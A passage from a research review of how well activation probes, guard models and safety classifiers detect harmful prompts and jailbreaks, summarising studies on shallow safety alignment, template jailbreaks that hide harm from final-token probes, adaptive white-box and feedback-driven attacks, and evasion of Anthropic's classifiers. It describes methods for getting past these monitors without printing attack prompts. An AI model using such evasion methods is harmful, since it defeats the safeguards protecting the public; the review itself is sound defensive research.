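- *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a similar structure in five model families.
- Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 7B. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgements barely changed.

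The harmfulness and refusal signals are still connected. Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless prompts by pushing along the harmfulness direction, though the effect was much weaker in the other two models. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that the connection depends on the components that carry the refusal signal. Without them, even very large increases in harm recognition produced no refusals. A probe that reads the refusal signal will therefore catch many harmful prompts but miss those that the model recognises as harmful and does not refuse.

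### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

Safety training can lead a probe to pick up refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each token of a set of harmful answers. They found large differences for the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

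The opening of an answer matters so much because models tend to continue as they have begun. The base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share dropped to 2.1%. Conversely, starting a safety-trained model's answers with harmful text raised its rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

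Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. A model trained on scores of its own answers soon starts its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so its training includes almost no recoveries from a harmful start. Later theoretical work, including *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), argues that training adjustments naturally concentrate on early response tokens.

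The model computes the first response token at the final prompt token, so a probe there reads activations at the point where safety training has had most of its effect. This may be why MULI needed so few examples. It also suggests that a prompt that changes how the model begins its response could remove much of the signal the probe uses. Both are inferences, since Qi and colleagues studied the models' outputs and did not test probes.

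Newer training methods can spread the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before it decides how to respond, and the effect of training peaks around that decision. In such a model, the first response token may no longer be the best place to look for harm.

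### Evidence at another token

A single-token probe uses the activations of only one token. The final prompt token's activations can contain information from every earlier token, but the model uses that position to begin its answer, and the activations there need not reflect a harmful sentence in the middle of a long prompt. Doda found jailbreaks that a probe missed at the final token but detected at the tokens of the harmful request.

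The final token still has advantages. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens after the user's instruction, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%, so refusal appears to depend heavily on these tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that open the model's turn into the middle of its answers, and found a much clearer sign of harm at the inserted tokens than at the answer's own.

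### The attacker's two aims

An attacker needs a low score from the probe and a useful answer from the model. Changing the prompt affects both because they depend on the same activations. The two aims conflict more when the probe's weight vector w overlaps more with the features the model needs to answer.

Evading the probe and getting a useful answer conflict most when the probe responds to the substance of the request. Hiding the substance lowers the probe's score but also gives the model less information to work from. Cunningham and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy loss under two disguises, although those disguises targeted other classifiers.

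If the probe has learned a typical phrasing, the conflict should largely disappear, because the same request can be phrased in many ways. It should also largely disappear if w lies along directions that the model doesn't use, as in the birth-year experiment, because a change along those directions would alter the score but not the answer. Both conclusions are inferences, and the second also assumes that some rewording can produce the required activation.

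If a probe measures the model's inclination to refuse, a prompt that weakens that inclination also lowers the probe's score, so the same change can help an attacker evade the probe and get an answer. Suppressing refusal doesn't necessarily make the answer worse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), impairing either a model's refusals or its ability to produce harmful answers left the other intact.

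A probe that reads harmfulness should be harder to evade, but it can still miss a harmful prompt because a model can understand what a request asks for without representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion-based jailbreaks sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal. Their detector, which reads harmfulness at the end of the instruction, caught 42% to 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, depending on the model. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, so some of the answers may have been useless to an attacker.

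A direct test would change a model's activations along a safety probe's weight vector w and measure how much worse the model's answers become. Emneby and colleagues' experiment on birth years comes close, but it did not involve a safety probe or harmful requests.

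## Tests with known jailbreaks

Static jailbreaks are a mild test for a probe, since nobody designed them to evade it. Many are templates, such as a role-play scenario, with a slot for the harmful request. Researchers can run a probe on the same request with and without the template, so any fall in the score must come from the template.

The requests need to vary as well. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors that read a model's internal signals, notes that the prompts in one released jailbreak set share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the text added to it. A detector could do well on that set by recognising that request. The paper replaces the shared request with 850 different ones and also tests them without the added text.

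### The same requests, plain and wrapped

Doda made this comparison for probes on the final prompt token of three open chat models. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a system that uses a probe to detect harm and then switches on an extra component to steer the model towards refusing. Doda used SafeSwitch's published probe for Llama 3.1 8B and trained similar probes for Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The training data contained plain harmful and benign prompts but no jailbreaks.

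The harmful requests in the test came from SorryBench, a public collection, and were not in the probes' training data. Doda first scored them unchanged, then scored 900 jailbreak prompts made by inserting them into templates from HarmBench. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose safe questions contain alarming words.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, plain requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
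| Recall, same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| False positive rate on harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes missed a larger share of harmful prompts, up from about 5% to between 13% and 36%. The requests were the same in both conditions, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the increase. The probes also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in two other collections.

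Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flagged a quarter to a third of the harmless XSTest prompts. Those prompts are unusually hard to classify, so the rate in ordinary traffic would probably be much lower. Doda does not report recall at a fixed false positive rate, so the figures can't be compared with those for MULI, the first-token detector.

The study also does not report how often the models refused the prompts that the probes missed. In SafeSwitch, when the probe misses a prompt, the extra component does not switch on, so the model's own safety training is the only protection.

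Kramár and colleagues found that every detector they tested for Gemini missed at least 1% of a set of existing cyber jailbreaks, so such misses are not limited to small research probes.

### Why a bigger probe did not help

SafeSwitch's probe is slightly more complex than w·h + b. It computes 64 weighted sums of the activation and combines them into a classification, so it can respond to up to 64 directions. If jailbreaks evaded the probe because 64 directions are too few, a wider probe should catch them.

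Doda retrained the probes with up to 1,024 weighted sums. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo, and fluctuated between 83.1% and 91.9% for Mistral. The study gives no false positive rates for the wider probes, so the gains may come from flagging more prompts of every kind. The results were probably poor because the training prompts contained no jailbreaks, so nothing in training fitted the extra sums to what jailbreaks change.

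To find out what the probes were missing, Doda measured "probe-visible energy". The calculation starts with a direction d, the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Part of d lies in the space spanned by the probe's 64 sets of weights, and only that part can affect the verdict. The measure is

visible energy = ‖part of d inside that space‖² / ‖d‖²

Suppose d = (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the probe uses only the first two numbers. The visible part is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the visible energy is 5²/13² = 25/169, or about 15%.

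Doda calculated the measure for four differences between groups:

| Difference between | Llama | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| SorryBench requests and harmless XSTest prompts | 6.7% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Caught and missed jailbreaks | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Missed jailbreaks and benign training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

Missed jailbreaks differed from benign prompts at the final token, but 96% to 98% of the squared difference lay in directions that have no effect on the linear probe's output.

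Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would have an average visible energy of 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The missed jailbreaks have about twice that. But even the difference that the Llama probe was trained to find has a visible energy of only 9.0%, so a low percentage doesn't by itself prevent a probe from detecting a difference. Visible energy is also based on squared lengths, so an energy of 3.5% means that about 19% of the difference by length falls inside the probe's space.

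The low figure for missed jailbreaks is also partly a result of how Doda selected them. The group consists of prompts that the probe had scored as safe, and such prompts must resemble benign ones in the directions the probe uses. Some of the hidden difference is also unrelated to harm, because the jailbreaks differ from the benign training prompts in style and format, and an ideal probe would ignore much of that.

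A second calculation compared the direction from missed to caught jailbreaks with the direction from benign to harmful training prompts. Their cosine was 0.68 to 0.78 within the probe's space, but only 0.32 to 0.39 without that restriction. The probes therefore caught a jailbreak mainly when its final activation still resembled that of a plain harmful request.

### What the probe scored at earlier tokens

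A probe trained on the final token can also score any other token in the prompt. Doda searched for the original request in the jailbreaks that the probe missed and found it in 87 of 250 cases for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo. In all 279 of these prompts, the probe's score passed the threshold within the request but was below it at the final token. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998 for Llama and Mistral and 0.946 for OLMo, out of a maximum of 1. At the final token, the average scores were between 0.12 and 0.17.

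Doda concludes that the probe fails because of its position, since the request registers as harmful where it appears but the template hides this by the end of the prompt. This would agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts that the model answered still look harmful at the end of the instruction but not at the final prompt token.

However, a further test by Doda shows that the evidence is much weaker than "every located miss" suggests. A detector that uses the highest score from any token flags 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts. For Llama, the highest score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the located requests. A high score somewhere in a request is therefore not evidence that the probe has detected harm. The later drop doesn't distinguish the jailbreaks either, because scores for the harmless prompts also fell, to an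 average of 0.229.

The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores at other positions have no clear meaning, which is probably part of the problem. The study doesn't include the fairer check of putting harmless requests into the same templates and scoring the same positions. It also leaves out the 417 misses in which the search did not find the request. Some of those templates may have altered the wording, and the probe may have had less to detect at any token.

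The activations at earlier tokens could still be useful even if this probe's scores at those tokens are not. Doda's model of how activations change along the prompt caught about nine in ten of the misses, with fewer false positives than the original probes.

### New types of jailbreak

Doda's probes had never trained on a jailbreak, but an older study gives reason to doubt that adding some to the training data would protect against new types. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models. They trained probes on the final prompt token to predict whether each attempt would succeed. An automatic grader labeled each attempt by judging whether the model's answer fulfilled the request.

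When the test contained the same attack methods as the training data, the probes correctly predicted whether an attack had succeeded more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Guessing would have given 50%, because half of the attacks had succeeded. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. On the method left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. A probe does worse than guessing when the pattern it learned in training is reversed in the new attack.

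More complex probes had the same difficulty, so the linear form was not the main cause. Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, but add that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes could not detect. Probes did consistently better on unseen methods with Mistral's model, which had no explicit safety training.

These probes had to distinguish jailbreak attempts that worked from attempts that failed, whereas a safety probe has to detect harmful prompts. All 300 requests were harmful, so a detector that flagged every attempt would have caught every harmful prompt but been useless for telling which attempts worked. The study is good evidence that no single signal of jailbreak success carries over between attacks, but it provides much less evidence about signals of harm.

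### New collections of plain requests

Probes can fail to generalise even without a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues' classifiers did so on two unfamiliar collections of prompts. On one, HarmBench, the classifiers caught at most 30.5% of the plain harmful prompts, while Doda's probes caught nearly all of them.

The training data is the most likely reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues trained each classifier on general instructions and one of two collections of harmful prompts. Classifiers trained on one collection caught 10.5% to 30.5% of HarmBench, while those trained on the other caught 0% to 7.5%. However, the two studies also used different probes and models, and neither tried the other's training set.

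The failures remained when Wang and colleagues read activations from the first, middle and last layers, tested both base and chat models, and replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so they reacted to alarming words as well as to the sentence structures that set harmful training prompts apart.

Other studies have found similar shortcuts:

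- *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) trained two probes and then had them compare two harmless collections. A probe that detects only harm should score the two alike, with an AUC of 0.5. A middle-layer probe had an AUC of 0.79, and an early-layer one 0.87. The early-layer probe was better at telling harmless collections apart than at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, where its AUC was 0.64.
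- *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied attacks that hide instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. The median AUC was 0.99 in the usual test but 0.87 when each attack was compared with a matching conversation that had no attack in it. Training on matched pairs brought it to 0.98.

Despite these shortcuts, probes seem to detect more than surface wording. Tsatsos compared probes with a classifier that received only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On prompts from OR-Bench, a different collection, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, depending on the model.

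A threshold set on one collection of prompts can miss most of the toxic prompts in another, even when the probe's ranking of prompts partly carries over. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those prompts had lower scores overall.

The models themselves may be better than the probes at recognizing harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right about at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in the two collections on which the classifiers had failed. But the question gives the model something new to compute, and that computation may produce the judgement, so the result doesn't prove that the answer was already available at the token the classifier read.

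David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to exploit this effect. They appended a short instruction to classify the user's prompt, then applied a linear probe at the end of the instruction. They used 13 collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, and always tested the probe on a collection it had not been trained on. The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose probe was already near the maximum.

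Surprisingly, the instruction helped even when it did not mention harm. Asking for an unexplained label of "A" or "B" raised the AUC by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points, so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. On HarmBench with Llama, the instruction with meaningful labels raised the AUC from 81 to 91 out of 100. Even the 81 without the instruction is far from the near-total failures that Wang and colleagues reported, probably because the probe had trained on a dozen other collections.

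### A signal that outlasts the jailbreak

No probe can detect a jailbreak that removes every trace of harm from the model's activations, but Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that successful jailbreaks usually leave some traces. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has many heads, and the model adds their outputs together.

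The comparison needed pairs of prompts: a plain harmful request that the model refused, and a jailbreak version that it answered. Out of roughly 10,000 attack prompts, only 378 for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B met both conditions. For each head, Yin and colleagues measured how much its output at the end of the instruction pointed along the refusal direction. They then compared the spread of these values across benign prompts, refused requests and successful jailbreaks, using the overlap

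overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the values for two kinds of prompt. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

In Llama 3, 118 of the 416 heads examined had an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and benign prompts, so they distinguished the two fairly well. Jailbreaks suppressed 21 of these heads, left 80 much the same, and made 17 more active. In Llama 2, jailbreaks suppressed 20 of 82 such heads. In both models, at least three quarters of the heads that responded to harm continued to do so while the model was answering the harmful request.

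The suppressed heads were mostly in the first four layers. When the researchers suppressed them artificially, Llama 3 went from refusing plain harmful requests to answering 99.5% of them, and Llama 2 answered 83.7%. When they suppressed the same number of random heads, the rates were 4.0% and 10.2%. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by disabling a small part of what produces refusals, while leaving most of the harm signal intact.

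The exact counts are less reliable than this general picture. Yin and colleagues chose 0.5 as the cut-off for overlap and report that their main conclusions hold from 0.4 to 0.6, but the number of suppressed heads in Llama 3 goes from 7 to 45 over that range. The remaining signal is also weaker, with average activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers 28% lower for successful jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests in Llama 3, and 44% lower in Llama 2.

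It is also unclear how much of the remaining signal concerns harm. Yin and colleagues split each head's response into the part due to the harmful request and the part due to the jailbreak template. The suppressed heads and the more active heads responded similarly to the request, but the template lowered the response of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the more active heads by about as much. The more active heads may therefore be responding partly to the style of a jailbreak, in which case a harmless request in the same template could also activate them.

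The researchers built a detector from the heads that best separate harmful from benign prompts, without training a classifier. They measured its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts, where 1 is perfect. Across ten datasets, the version for Llama 3 averaged 0.888, compared with guard model scores of 0.880 for WildGuard, 0.877 for Qwen3Guard and 0.599 for Llama Guard 3. These averages are weighted by dataset size, and about 39% of the prompts come from one dataset on which Llama Guard 3 did badly.

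On HarmBench's jailbreaks alone, the Llama 3 detector scored 0.891 and WildGuard 0.922. The Llama 2 version scored 0.797, below the 0.832 from using the model's own refusals as the detector. Evidently, it is not always easy to build a good detector from a surviving signal.

### How the results fit together

Kirch and colleagues found that jailbreaks have little in common, while Yin and colleagues found a signal that persists through several kinds of attack. Both results can hold, because attacks could disable refusal in different ways and still leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact. If so, a probe trained to detect harm would generalize to new jailbreaks better than one trained to predict jailbreak success. No study has yet trained both probes on the same prompts and compared them on attack types absent from the training data.

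The surviving heads may also help explain Doda's misses. A probe on the full activation receives the sum of all the heads' outputs, so a template that lowers some heads' output can offset what the others contribute. A detector that scores each head separately avoids this. This explanation is an inference from studies that used different models and took activations from different positions. Also, the persuasion jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal itself.

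## Tests with prompts built to defeat the detector

A static test measures how well a detector handles a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker whose prompt fails can try another. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the possible phrasings of a harmful request, so that its recall on a random sample is about 99%. Someone who tries 100 phrasings at random has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of finding one that the probe misses, and with 300 phrasings the chance is 95%. Random guessing would work less well in practice, because real attempts resemble one another and tend to fail together, but an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than random guessing.

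Static tests also overstate how well a detector works because developers often train and test on the same kinds of attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% on a static benchmark to 96% with adaptive attacks.

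The gap between static and adaptive attack success rates depends on which cases researchers choose. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that let through few static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. However, the static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from a subset of 40 already known to be vulnerable, so part of the difference comes from the selection.

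An adaptive test can expose a weak detector, but passing one doesn't prove that a detector is strong, because the attack may not have been good enough. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

### Attacks on probes with full access

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known adaptive test of safety probes in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B using ordinary harmful and benign text, without jailbreaks, then tested the probes on established jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the logistic-regression probes caught more than 90% of the prompts for the median type of jailbreak. They did better on jailbreaks than Doda's probes, though the two studies used different attacks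 and thresholds.

Inputs built to fool the probe could often reduce its recall from 100% to 0% while the model still complied about 90% of the time. A model can therefore produce a harmful answer without showing harm along the probe's direction.

The strongest results assumed white-box access, including the ability to feed the model arbitrary numbers in place of words. That is realistic for someone who runs an open model on their own computer, but a customer of a chat service can only send text. Attacks limited to real text also lowered the recall of every probe, but by less, and the attacker could still see the probe's score.

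Bailey and colleagues also found no single piece of real text that evaded a probe across many requests, so each request needed its own attack. This makes evasion more work, although it wouldn't stop someone with only one question. The real-text results come from only 20 harmful requests. Even if a probe caught none of them, its true recall could be as high as about 14%.

A linear probe ignores every direction at right angles to its weights, so a natural response is to use a detector that takes every direction into account. Bailey and colleagues tested one that measures how far an activation lies from typical benign activations, with each direction scaled by how much benign activations vary along it. Their attacks fooled this detector too, because they produced activations that lay among the benign ones but still led to harmful answers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) takes this as evidence against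 the idea that having thousands of dimensions is enough to protect a detector.

Inputs built to evade one detector often evaded others too, so keeping the type of detector secret offers limited protection. However, the transfer was uneven, and some combinations showed none.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a smaller test of a probe that reads the beginning of the answer. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two adaptive types that did not use its scores to select inputs. When the attacker chose inputs that the probe scored low, it caught only 65%, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. A similar probe, trained on a Mistral model to catch one specific kind of attack, caught none of the adaptive attacks.

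The Llama probe blocked every attempt at one other type of attack, but it also blocked every benign answer with a similar opening, so it was reacting to the form of the answer rather than to harm.

### A black-box test of a different kind of probe

Most attackers know less than Bailey and colleagues assumed. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, examined what an attacker could do with feedback alone. The probe they targeted detects "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm or large benefits, rather than toxic ones. A worried question about a medical diagnosis would count as high-stakes without being toxic.

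The researchers asked a language model to write conversations that the probe would misclassify. After each round, the model was told which ones had worked and, briefly, why. It never saw the probe's weights or the activations. Another model judged whether each conversation was high-stakes.

The table shows the share of conversations that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B misclassified in the first round and in the second half of the test. A miss is a high-stakes conversation that the probe did not flag.

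| Model writing the conversations | Misses, first round | Misses, second half | False alarms, first round | False alarms, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker, the probe's miss rate rose from 8.0% to 63.6%. A developer would have had little reason to expect this from the static tests, where the probe had an average AUC of 0.91 on datasets it had not trained on. The miss rate also depended heavily on the attacker's ability. GPT-OSS 120B hardly improved with feedback, so a developer who had tested the probe only with that model would have thought it fairly robust.

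Many of the mistakes evidently happened because the probes had learned to rely partly on style, much as Wang and colleagues' classifiers relied on sentence structure. One probe missed important hospital tasks when the conversation described them in a bland, procedural tone. Another, on Qwen3 8B, flagged the purchase of a 99-cent set of drawing brushes because the licence was full of legal warnings.

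For several reasons, the 63.6% is not an estimate of how often a toxicity probe would fail:

- The attacker wrote both sides of each conversation. A real user writes only the prompt, and the model may answer in words that give the subject away.
- The attacker did not also have to get a model to comply with a harmful request.
- The probes combined information from many tokens, so they were not simple linear probes on the final prompt token.
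- A version of GPT-5 judged the conversations. The researchers disagreed with some of its labels, such as a "high-stakes" verdict on a customer's trouble with updating a mailing address.

The rise between the first round and the later ones is harder to dismiss, because the judge and the rules stayed the same throughout. It suggests that feedback helps attackers even when they learn little more than whether an attempt succeeded.

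### Open guard models

Tests of open guard models range from unfamiliar prompts to attacks that use the guard's own score. In the mildest test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Although the title mentions adversarial attacks, the new prompts were not adaptive, since nobody revised them in response to the guards' classifications.

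Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, or 49 out of 145. Young suggests that the guard's training data may have included some of the public prompts. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. A small drop doesn't mean a guard is accurate, because a guard that classified half of each set correctly would show no drop.

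Besides novelty, the two sets differ in subtlety and in their proportion of harmful prompts. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or business, which makes them subtler than many older jailbreaks. Nearly all of the new prompts are harmful (135 of 145), while the set behind the 91.0% score appears to include hundreds of harmless conversations, which are easy to classify. Qwen3Guard probably did do worse on the new prompts, but the 57-point gap can't all be due to memorised test data.

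Young also found that two of the guards, including the Granite model, sometimes produced harmful content when they should have output a label. This can happen because a guard is a language model and can follow a prompt's instructions. A probe cannot fail this way because it outputs only a number.

In stronger tests, the attack adapts to the guard. Zhang and colleagues ran three such attacks, one of which got 93% of its prompts past Meta's Prompt Guard. Their own detector, SelfGrader, remained stable under all three and under an attack aimed at SelfGrader itself. Few other adaptive tests cover detectors that, like MULI, read first-token logits. But SelfGrader's developers ran these tests, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' own tests.

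Nasr and colleagues gave their attack access to the verdicts and confidence scores of four prompt injection detectors. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem, though the researchers consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

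These rates may be too pessimistic for toxic prompts. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, and a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging a lot of legitimate text. For example, an instruction to delete a file is harmful only if the user doesn't want it deleted. But a request for dangerous information has to specify the information, so its text usually contains more for a guard to detect.

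### Anthropic's earlier classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic guard system that used an input classifier to judge the prompt and an output classifier to judge the answer. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, found two weaknesses. They could split a harmful request across a longer, harmless-looking context so that the input classifier did not recognise it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier sometimes couldn't interpret without the prompt.

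The exchange classifier addresses both problems by evaluating the answer together with the prompt. A split request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to combine the pieces. Disguised wording is also easier to interpret when the classifier has the instructions behind it.

To compare the two systems, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions that were detailed enough to score at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards. In the table, a universal attack is one that got answers to all eight.

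| Measure | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Universal attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Average hours to find a universal attack | 27 | 100 |
| Share of ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query. It also refused less ordinary traffic, so the improvement did not come from flagging more of everything. But it cost about 50% more to run.

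The counts are too small to prove the exchange classifier is better. At the earlier system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The queries were also not independent, since one person may send thousands while developing a single attack. The systems protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt this made much difference. The explanation of why the exchange classifier should work better is at least as persuasive as these counts.

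Most of the queries behind the rate of 8.8 per million were failed steps towards an attack, and a successful attack can be reused, so the rate doesn't measure the share of harmful prompts that the classifier misses. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that an automated black-box attack evaded Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. The test used only 25 prompts, but with rates this high, a large sample isn't needed to show that the attack usually works.

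### What disguise costs the attacker

Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. For example, two disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The test offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The first disguise left the model with only 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half.

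Losses varied as widely in earlier work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91%, while a few attacks caused almost none. An attack's success rate had no apparent connection with the loss it caused. The paper also found that losses were no smaller in more capable models. That would have helped defenders, because the losses would have persisted as models improved.

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of science questions and measured how much of its normal accuracy each model lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, using maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%.

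Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request and the answer, and the more capable models handled the encodings better. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Both choices could partly explain the disagreement with the 2025 paper, which tested different models and attacks.

The attack that evaded the deployed classifier was among those that reduced the models' ability the least. The models that the classifier protects lost less than 5% of their accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 2%. Versions of the attack that lowered the classifier's score further did not make the answers worse. Evading the classifier in this case hardly conflicted with getting good answers, presumably because the attack changed how the classifier judged the question but left the question readable.

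Models still seem to lose more performance on difficult tasks. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly needs recall. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task over many steps, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar effect when they kept detectors from recognizing that a model was writing database code. The model still wrote the code, but more of it was wrong.

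The tax therefore offers some protection against long, complicated misuse, but very little against someone who wants a capable model to recall a fact. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### Whether probes resist pressure better than text classifiers

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, claims that probes and similar detectors resist adversarial attacks better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. This is plausible for disguised requests, because a probe uses the main model's interpretation of them.

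Some later results from Anthropic support the same conclusion. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes partly on prompts that red-teamers had written to attack other classifiers. The best linear probes did better than a separate classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the main model, and worse than one that uses 9%. That is a good result for probes, which take almost no computation to run.

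But the red-teamers did not know about the probes and had no access to them, so this was a static test of the probes. The researchers warn that probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is already trying to manipulate.

Probes did poorly in a direct comparison in 2026. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards for Vicuna 7B, including two linear probes and an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced. The researchers set the probes' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary instructions and used 100 harmful requests.

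The attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard and 3% of the time with the guard model. Neither probe measurably changed the success rate. The middle-layer probe had an AUC of 0.93 on unmodified prompts, but it blocked none of the attack prompts because the attack moved their scores into the same range as those of benign prompts.

The guard's success was also specific to that attack. A second attack got 19% of its attempts past the guard with a thirtieth as much searching. The guard also had an advantage over the probes, because it judged both the prompt and the answer while they judged only the prompt. Attacking one of the seven safeguards adaptively would have taken too much computation, so the seven were not tested equally hard. Vicuna has weak safety training, and on Llama 2, which refuses more, the attack succeeded too rarely to give precise estimates.

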